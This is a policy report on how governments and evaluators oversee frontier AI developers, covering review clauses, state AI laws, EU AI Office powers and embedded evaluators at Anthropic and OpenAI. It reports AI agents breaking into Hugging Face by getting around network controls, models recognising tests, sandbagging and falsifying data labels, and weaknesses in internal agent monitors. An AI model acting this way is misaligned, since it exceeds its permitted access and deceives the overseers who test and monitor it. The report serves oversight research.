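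### Which questions to give to laypeople

Suppose evaluators estimate a 1% chance that releasing a model would help someone shut down a city's hospitals for a week. A panel of residents would probably be bad at checking that estimate, which takes technical skill. But knowing how to test a model does not qualify anyone to decide whether the risk is worth taking. The people who depend on those hospitals have a better claim to make that decision than the developer, which would earn revenue from the release.

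The two kinds of question are not always easy to separate. Evaluators make value judgements when they choose which dangers to test for and how much doubt to tolerate, and a layperson can reasonably ask why they left something out. Experts can also steer a panel without lying to it. Cambridge Day says that the scientists who favoured the research had both the data and the more polished argument on their side, and a frontier developer could spend heavily on presenting its case. A panel should therefore hear from critics and have a technical adviser whom the developer did not choose.

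Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than it was in Cambridge, where the board could ask for laboratory plans and much of the dispute took place in public. A panel judging a frontier model might need details of security flaws that would be dangerous to publish. Its members could accept a duty of confidentiality, as jurors do in some trials, or an independent evaluator could summarise the evidence for them. A summary is safer, but the panel would see only what the evaluator thought important.

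The time laypeople need also limits what they can do. The Cambridge board took four months to answer one question, and a developer might release two models in that time. A panel would be more useful for setting the maximum level of risk for any release, which experts could then apply to each new model. The council's moratorium kept the riskier experiments from starting while the residents worked. Without a similar pause, an AI developer could release a model while the panel was still debating whether it should be released.

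## What happens to laws with expiry dates and review clauses

Cambridge repealed its rules on DNA research by mistake in 1978. Legislators can also decide in advance when a law will expire or must be reviewed. This is appealing for AI because a rule written for this year's models may be useless in two years. American legislatures have tried it for fifty years, with mixed results.

### Five ways to keep a law up to date

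- A sunset clause ends a law or public body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies, has had an expiry date since Congress passed it in 2008.
- A compulsory review makes somebody reassess a law by a set date but leaves it in force meanwhile. Since 1998 the Federal Communications Commission has had to go through its rules for telecoms companies in every even-numbered year and ask whether competition has made any of them unnecessary, as Gersen notes in *Temporary Legislation* (2007).
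- An event can also start a review. When a failed American bank costs the federal deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general has to examine why it failed and how well officials supervised it.
- A delayed start gives companies and officials time to prepare. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to start two years later.
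- An updating power lets officials change a number without passing a new law. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The European Commission can change that figure, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months.

### What the states got from their sunset laws

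Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. Under these laws, an agency would close on a fixed date unless legislators reviewed its work and voted to keep it. The Congressional Research Service (2011) traces the idea to the Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group frustrated by its attempts to reform the state's regulators. By 1982, 36 states had some form of sunset law, according to McMurtry's *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002).

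Common Cause counted 271 boards and agencies that states had abolished in the first six years, but by January 1989 the total had reached only 325. States reorganised or merged many others, but they seem to have abolished the easiest targets early. Gersen cites the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi, who guessed that states had abolished only trivial regulations that they would have repealed anyway.

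Supporters said that abolition was never the main aim. In a Common Cause survey held in the Alaska Legislature's papers, two-thirds of respondents from states with sunset laws thought greater efficiency and accountability were main benefits. Legislators could document savings in at least a sixth of the states that held reviews. Common Cause was not a neutral judge of sunset laws, because it had popularised them.

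Reviews also take time and money. Alabama's legislature took on so many at once that it could do few of them seriously. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they brought in. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) describes a 2001 survey in which 32 of 45 states had adopted a sunset process at some point, and half of those had since dropped it.

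Texas kept its sunset process and gave the reviews to a standing commission. The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) explains that the commission holds public hearings and recommends whether to continue, reform or abolish each agency, and that an agency closes automatically if lawmakers do nothing. In 2024 and 2025 the commission reviewed 13 bodies, and the legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations. In practice the process seems to reform agencies more than it abolishes them. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* credits the process with closing unnecessary agencies and lowering spending, though the commission is assessing its own work.

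In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Ryan Quandt summarises his recent study with Tanner Jones of about sixty years of state data. They found that adopting a sunset law was associated with a 27% rise in economic output per person within ten years. It is very hard to believe that reviewing state agencies had such a large effect, and the estimate becomes meaningfully smaller when the researchers exclude poorly matched states. Their finding that the gains taper off after about five years is more credible. Quandt suggests that agencies learn how to survive a review, which fits the slowdown in abolitions.

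The best-supported benefit of state sunset laws is that they clear out obsolete boards. This would hardly apply to a new AI regulator, which would have no backlog of them. The Texas model, in which a permanent staff reviews a few bodies at a time, is more relevant.

### The argument for temporary laws

Gersen, a law professor, thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks. Legislators know little when they first act, and a frightening event can make the public overestimate a danger. A second vote a few years later lets legislators use what they have learned. It may also make lobbyists more honest, because a company that misleads legislators now will have to face them again when the law comes up for renewal.

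He admits that legislators may ignore the new information. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on whom employers hired. But renewal is not automatic, since Congress let a tax break for legal services expire in 1992. Kysar (2011) disagrees with his broader case and argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

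A temporary law can also give misleading results. Gersen points out that firms may do too little to comply with a costly rule if they expect it to expire. For example, an AI developer facing a two-year audit law might hire a few contractors instead of rebuilding its record-keeping system. Legislators would then see disappointing audits and let the law expire, although a permanent version might have worked.

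### Section 702, renewed until it wasn't

US intelligence agencies had nearly 350,000 foreign targets under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2025, and they also collect the messages Americans exchange with those targets. Congress has set a new expiry date each time it renewed Section 702, and these renewals have generally been its opportunity to amend the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The 2012 renewal changed little, the January 2018 renewal added rules on searching the collected data, and the April 2024 renewal made extensive changes.

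The 2024 changes restricted the agencies' powers in some ways and expanded them in others. Congress banned one kind of collection and tightened control of politically sensitive FBI searches. It also widened the range of companies that must help them and let agencies collect information on the international drug trade.

The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 law turned the FBI's existing approval procedures into legal requirements, so it cannot explain the whole fall. The approaching expiry date may have given the FBI a reason to clean up its practices, but the totals alone cannot show this.

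Section 702 was next due to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress extended it by ten days and then until 12 June. The House had passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension as members left for a recess, as Roll Call reported in *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The next day section 702 lapsed for the first time since 2008.

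The surveillance continued anyway, because a special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time and had reportedly done so in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay valid until their own expiry dates, and that companies must keep obeying them. By one estimate, the last day of collection will be 17 March 2027.

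A month after the lapse, Congress seemed in no rush to renew the law, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). In November intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore it, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, noted that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme, which gave supporters a reason to hurry. By early December Congress had not restored the law.

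*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* helps explain the delay. It argues that renewal depends on whether key politicians can accept the permanent policy that would apply without the temporary law. Little changed in June, so politicians could accept the lapse. March is the deadline that matters, because after it the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target.

Anyone drafting an expiry date for an AI inspectorate would have to decide whether its orders stay in force afterwards. If they do, an accidental lapse does little harm, but legislators can ignore the deadline. If the orders end at once, a developer ordered to stop training could wait for the law to expire.

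### An overseer that made too many enemies

Congress created the office of independent counsel in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, to investigate presidents and other senior officials. A panel of judges chose the prosecutor, because an attorney general who works for the president has a conflict of interest. The law was originally set to expire after five years. Congress renewed it several times, let it lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it expire for good in 1999.

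The conflict of interest remained, but long investigations of the Reagan and Clinton administrations had given both parties reasons to dislike the office. The Justice Department replaced it with special counsels whom the attorney general appoints, so much of the original problem returned.

The independent counsels drew serious complaints about their cost and lack of restraint, so the law's lapse was not simply revenge. It still shows a danger for AI oversight. An inspectorate that delays an important model may have to seek renewal while the developer, its investors and its customers are angry, while one that never delays anything will be renewed more easily.

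### Who gains from the default

If a law expires by default, its opponents only have to block the vote to renew it. The 1994 federal ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent, and press coverage that Gersen cites attributed this to gun lobbying and election-year politics. Having a law continue by default helps its supporters, who then only have to block repeal. It also helps agencies, as well as companies that have already paid to comply and would like new competitors to face the same cost.

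A law with an expiry date can be likely to pass each renewal and still be likely to lapse within a few renewals. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI law needs renewal every two years and has an 80% chance each time. It has only a 41% chance of surviving four renewals. A permanent law with a 5% chance of repeal in each two-year period would have an 81% chance of lasting as long.

Gersen adds that expiry dates favour legislators over officials, because officials must ask the legislature to renew their powers. Expiry dates also let the current majority set part of a later majority's agenda. In 1992, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs.

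A temporary law is worth less than a permanent one to the groups that want it. If a law is worth *v* a year to an industry, and the industry values each later year at a fraction *δ* of the year before, a permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − *δ*). With *δ* at 0.9, that is ten times *v*, while a five-year law is worth about 4.1 times *v*. Likewise, an industry has less reason to fight a burdensome law that will soon end, so an AI law may need an expiry date to pass.

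The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton expected each renewal vote to protect the public by drawing attention to any abuse. This works when people are paying attention. But public alarm about an AI accident may have faded by the time a law is up for renewal, while large developers can afford lobbyists every time. It therefore seems safer to keep an overseer's basic powers in force, with compulsory reviews, than to let them expire.

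### Review dates in current AI laws

The EU's AI Act relies mostly on review clauses. Under Article 112, the European Commission must consider once a year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether to add new areas to the high-risk list and strengthen the system of supervision. It must also assess by that date whether its AI Office has enough powers and resources. A report on the whole Act is due by 2 August 2029, and then every four years. The Commission can propose amendments, but the Act stays in force even if a review date is missed.

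The EU then delayed one of the law's main parts before it took effect. Duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The argument for waiting was reasonable, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. But companies that had prepared on time paid for work that slower competitors could put off. The delay also weakens the first reviews, because when the Commission's report is due in August 2028, the main high-risk duties will have applied for only eight months and the duties for regulated products will start that same day.

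California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. These definitions determine which models and developers the law covers. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. Developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year.

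New York's RAISE Act creates an office that must report annually. It also requires developers to review their frameworks. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. Audits and framework reviews check what companies do and may produce useful evidence about the law, but they don't require anyone to assess whether the law itself still makes sense.

### Eight models between annual reviews

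Anthropic released at least eight leading models in the year to 5 December 2026, or about one every six and a half weeks, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one model. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, and selected partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 followed, then Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

| Time between reviews | Existing example | Releases between reviews at this pace |
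|---|---|---|
| One year | California's definitions | 8 |
| Two years | American telecoms rules | 16 |
| Four years | The AI Act's main evaluations | 32 |

Four years is a long time in the AI industry. A review on 5 December 2022 would have come five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before Anthropic had released any model to the public. The next review would be due now.

Most new models do not require a new law, so the table makes the problem look worse than it is. The delay between an unexpected development and the next scheduled review matters more. California's first review is due almost nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, and more than five months after OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Act's August 2028 reports will come more than two years after both events.

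### Reviews that start with an event

A law could instead require a review within, say, 60 days of a serious incident or of a model reaching a defined capability. This would have brought both of those surprises to officials' attention in 2026. It would also spare them a full review in a year when little had changed.

Developers could game such triggers. If a test score starts a review, a developer can keep the score low by testing with weak prompts or poor tools, much as factories' auditors in Gujarat reported pollution just below the legal limit. If the trigger is the computing power used in training, the developer can shift more of the work to later stages that the definition leaves out. It can also describe a large change as a minor update.

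Incident triggers work only if someone notices the incident, which took OpenAI weeks, and admits that it was serious. They also favor developers that don't look for incidents, because a developer that searches its logs thoroughly will set off more reviews.

Outsiders can abuse triggers as well. A competitor might report trivial incidents to tie up a rival's staff, and an overseer with too many reviews could end up like Alabama's legislature. Companies may also be able to delay a trigger if they influence the event it depends on. The Commission first proposed that the AI Act's high-risk duties should start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or by fixed dates at the latest. Companies help write those standards, so some would have had a reason to work slowly. The final amendment used only fixed dates.

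An independent body should decide whether a trigger for reviewing the law has been met, using logs and test results that the developer did not select. An annual review should also take place regardless of triggers. A developer that hides an incident could then delay scrutiny of the law by at most a year, although the annual reviewers would still have to discover the incident.

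## What governments can inspect today

The laws due for review over the next three years give officials very different access to frontier developers. In California, New York and Illinois, officials mostly receive documents that developers write about themselves. The European Commission can demand access to a model, and since August 2026 it can fine a developer that refuses. The British and American government institutes that test frontier models have no such powers and need developers' consent.

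### Four laws side by side

The table compares the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The EU column includes the Act's code of practice, a detailed set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Companies that don't sign must comply in some other way.

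| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Same | Same | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| What they publish | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, with the framework due from 2028 | Summary of training content |
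| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having reason to believe one has occurred | Same as New York | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Outside tests or audits | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | External evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| Can officials enter or test? | No such right | No such right | No such right | They can test models, but the Commission lists no right to enter offices |
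| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

The state laws do more than the "no such right" row suggests, because they make a developer's own promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its published safety framework violates the law in all three states. It can still rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. One drawback is that every firm promise now carries legal risk, which gives a lawyer reviewing a draft framework good reason to change "we will" to "we may consider". Stelling and colleagues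 gave developers low scores for that kind of wording.

Developers may also remove trade secrets, security details and some other matters from what they publish, but they have to describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. California and Illinois also give the government a source other than the developer by protecting employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general. These laws protect only staff whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so other employees would have to rely on more general whistleblower law.

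### Would a state have heard about Hugging Face?

The three states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly and in almost the same words. Three of the definition's four categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

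Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents got around controls, but OpenAI could argue that bypassing a network restriction is not deception, or that the risk of a catastrophe did not materially increase, though it might well lose that argument. It is odd that laws written to make developers report incidents do not clearly cover the best-known AI incident of 2026.

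The states' reporting periods also start at different times. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. For the Hugging Face break-in, California's period would probably have started in July, when OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Under New York's rule, an attorney general could argue that the company had the necessary facts weeks earlier. That rule therefore gives developers a reason to investigate strange traffic promptly.

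Large developers also have to send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. The three laws give officials no other regular information about unreleased models. But a summary can include only what the assessment covered, and officials have no right to run their own tests to check it.

California's law has been in force for eleven months, and the public still has no official count of incidents. The first report is due in January 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals. New York's will follow in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

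### The Illinois audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency rules and assesses its internal controls in detail.

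In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so a developer that dislikes a strict audit can hire someone else the following year. The law bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the result. These protections are sensible but weaker than those that worked in Gujarat, where factories neither chose nor paid their auditors.

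State officials will not automatically see the whole report either. The developer has 30 days to publish it with redactions and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials ask for access, the act still allows the same redactions. The attorney general can seek documents through other legal powers, but only after suspecting a violation. The act could easily have given officials the full report, since it already exempts unredacted copies from freedom of information requests.

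### What the EU can demand, and what it has done

The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that its AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The office can now request information, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Refusing a request for information is punishable on its own, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

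EU fines are large enough to worry a frontier developer. Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum as the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover. On the $81 billion annual rate that Anthropic reported in October, 3% would be about $2.4 billion, or eight times the illustrative $300 million that a developer might gain by launching a month early. The real maximum would be lower, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year and Anthropic has grown quickly. But even if the fine were half as large, at $1.2 billion, a 25% chance of being caught would make the expected fine equal to the $300 million gain.

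The European Commission can escalate its oversight in steps and has started with the mildest. It calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use its powers where these are not sufficient. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than thirty companies received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

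OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies the EU AI Office questioned. In October Virkkunen disclosed that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that officials had found the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient. The office used a legal power to ask for more within weeks of getting it, which is an improvement on waiting for developers' own accounts.

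However, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Its rules apply mainly to models already on the EU market, and the break-ins happened during training and testing. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the AI Office could thoroughly inspect a model on sale in Europe but have little say over a more capable one that the same developer is still testing. The Commission takes a broader view. Asked about OpenAI's agents in September, its spokesman said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

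A recall would also do little about a model that only the developer's own staff and agents use. The developer could stop selling it in Europe and keep running it in California. An order to reduce the risk would be more useful, but it is unclear whether the Act covers internal use, and a developer might challenge the order in court.

By early December the Commission had not announced any fine, recall or compulsory model test. Four months is too short a time to conclude that it leaves these powers unused, as the Japanese nuclear agency did. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, so some observers evidently doubt that the leaders will.

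### Government testers who need permission

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without passing a law to give it powers. By its own account in 2025, it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading AI companies. Developers give it early access to models by agreement. It can publish findings and advise ministers, but it can't demand access to a model, delay a release or order a fix.

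The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a much smaller operation. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million to establish its predecessor, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to provide models before and after release. When the Commerce Department renamed the body in 2025, it also asked the centre to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. This resembles the conflict of missions at the Minerals Management Service, although the centre makes no regulatory decisions that the conflict could distort.

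Neither body needs permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which found them much easier to hijack with malicious instructions than leading American models. Government testers have the most freedom with open models, but these usually trail the frontier by some months, and testers depend on the companies they are assessing for access to the most capable models.

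The two institutes have access that most outsiders lack because AI companies cooperate with them. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, let the institutes attack non-public versions of their filters. A tester with an ordinary account could easily underestimate what a model can do, because the version customers get is meant to refuse dangerous requests.

Suppose the British institute tested a model with its safeguards switched off and found that the model could break into a well-defended company network, a risk the developer had rated as low. The institute could tell the developer and ministers and publish a warning, but a developer that disagreed could still release the model.

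Government testing also has technical limits. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute (AISI) found that models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test to hide its abilities, which researchers call "sandbagging". In a 2025 study, AISI tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Better detection would help every overseer, including those with stronger legal powers.

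### Powers on paper and the people to use them

To oversee AI developers, a government needs both the legal power to compel cooperation and skilled testers who can use it. The EU has stronger powers than Britain but a shorter record of testing. The European Commission has taken steps to catch up. It can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. It has also opened secure channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. Part-time experts can judge whether a developer's answer is plausible, but they can't replace a permanent team that could examine a model in depth within a few weeks.

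The states are further behind. In California and Illinois, incident reports go to the state emergency management agencies, whose staff mostly prepare for events such as floods. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. That seems the better choice, since the department's officials have examined firms that were reluctant to answer questions. The office can also write rules requiring additional reports, so it could respond to a new kind of risk without waiting for the legislature.

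New York and Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws, which should protect these offices from some of the budget trouble that weakened other regulators. Both states also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mainly gives names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed, so a developer could ignore the requirement for a year by paying $365,000 and the fees.

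If legal powers and testing skill have to come from different institutions, governments could combine them. The AI Office could use its right to demand a model and ask a more experienced institute to help test it, with suitable protection for the model's weights. The EU's code of practice already has signatories arrange independent evaluations, but a developer may not have to do so if it looks for qualified evaluators and fails to find any. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators have mostly worked through an external interface and have not seen the developer's live internal systems.

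### The argument over overlapping state laws

Developers and their lawyers have complained that each state adds another set of rules, and Levi and colleagues warn of an "emerging patchwork". Jones Walker points out that President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul wrote that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature then brought it closer to California's law.

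Supporters can reply that the state laws match quite well. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois use the same core template, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by California and New York as identical. One document can therefore serve several states. California and Illinois also stop their cities from adding rules. If Congress creates an equivalent system for reporting incidents, New York and California can let developers use it instead. Illinois can accept federal compliance more broadly if the federal rules include comparable audits.

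The supporters' argument is stronger. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and completes the Illinois audit would satisfy most of the requirements in all three states. It would still have to file forms with three agencies, but a company earning more than $500 million a year can afford that. California's legislators also argued that voluntary publication had not produced consistent information from every developer, and no binding federal standard has yet filled that gap.

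A more serious concern is how much legislators gave up to pass these laws. An analysis for the California State Assembly says they narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. These changes come closer than the cut in New York's fines to the evidence Carpenter and Moss want before anyone alleges capture, because an official document links them to the opposition. They still don't prove that the public is worse off, since the original bill might have failed. In Illinois, Rewind 93.5 reports that lawmakers kept the audit when they changed their bill in response to Anthropic, Senate Republicans, an advocacy group and the state's emergency agency.

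Trade groups criticised that audit partly over the lack of standards, according to Particle News, although OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill. SB 315 tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few such standards. Unless someone writes them before 2028, the first auditors will mostly compare each developer with the framework it wrote for itself.

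## What embedded evaluators have been able to see and publish

Illinois will not require audits until 2028, but outside evaluators have been working inside Anthropic and OpenAI since March 2026. The companies invited them and negotiated the terms. By early December the evaluators had finished four assignments and had started or agreed on several more. They saw far more than outsiders had previously seen at a frontier developer, though in the most important case the public got the evaluators' conclusions without most of the evidence.

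### Three days with a nearly finished model

Outside testers have usually had a model for a short time just before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also mentioned in 41–51% of samples that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low falsification rate was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

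Giving evaluators more time with the finished model would only partly help. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

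METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further. Four companies shared their most capable internal models with METR and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. METR still relied heavily on the companies' descriptions of their own systems, whereas an embedded evaluator can examine those systems directly.

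### Short visits to Anthropic and OpenAI

Charnock and colleagues describe METR's pilot at Anthropic in March as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. David Rein, METR's only member of the team, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and security systems. Anthropic fixed some of the vulnerabilities he found, and METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report on the model it was then using. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while some METR staff received a redacted copy.

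OpenAI hosted two exercises in the summer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days on site investigating what the agents had done. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The small team also had too much material to read, so it gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR's published findings became one of the few outside sources on the incident.

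From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research also tested the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), they could read the company's code, the monitor's settings and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several weaknesses and described them in a 61-page private report.

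METR published a shorter account on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. It stressed that its findings described the system on or before 21 July, and that it had not established how well the expanded version worked. OpenAI says it has since fixed the vulnerabilities that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not checked. This is a good practical argument for keeping evaluators embedded after they report their findings, so that they can test the fixes.

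METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a large amount of free computing from the companies it evaluates. This is much less of a conflict of interest than a fee would be, though an evaluator whose research relies on free access to the best models could still lose that access if it angers a developer.

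### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, without waiting for its rivals or a law. He thought such evaluators were key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and Musk and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, expressed general support.

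The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and has no penalties. Signatories are due to hire external auditors by 31 December and also have a December deadline for convening committees of their boards.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge on auditors as a promise to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company could therefore meet the deadline with a short pilot that never checks whether the company kept its promises. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, a claim that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

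A signatory that misses the deadline risks only bad publicity. That may be enough to make all six hire an auditor, since journalists can easily notice a missing one, but they are much less likely to notice an auditor who asks easy questions. The board committees could add more at Anthropic, whose 2025 framework scored poorly on this point, than at OpenAI, which already has a board committee for safety.

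### METR moves into Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The arrangement is meant to be ongoing. METR publishes its own risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto, but Anthropic can require redactions, which it describes as narrow.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit focused on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says it was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, which has unusually direct experience of what a badly monitored agent can do.

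METR's staff have access similar to that of bank examiners, but the two roles differ in almost every other way. Unlike examiners, METR's staff are there only because the company wants them, and they can't order it to do anything.

### How fast is Anthropic's research going?

The most informative report from an embedded evaluation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. If it is, each model helps build the next one sooner, and anyone checking the models has less and less time to do so.

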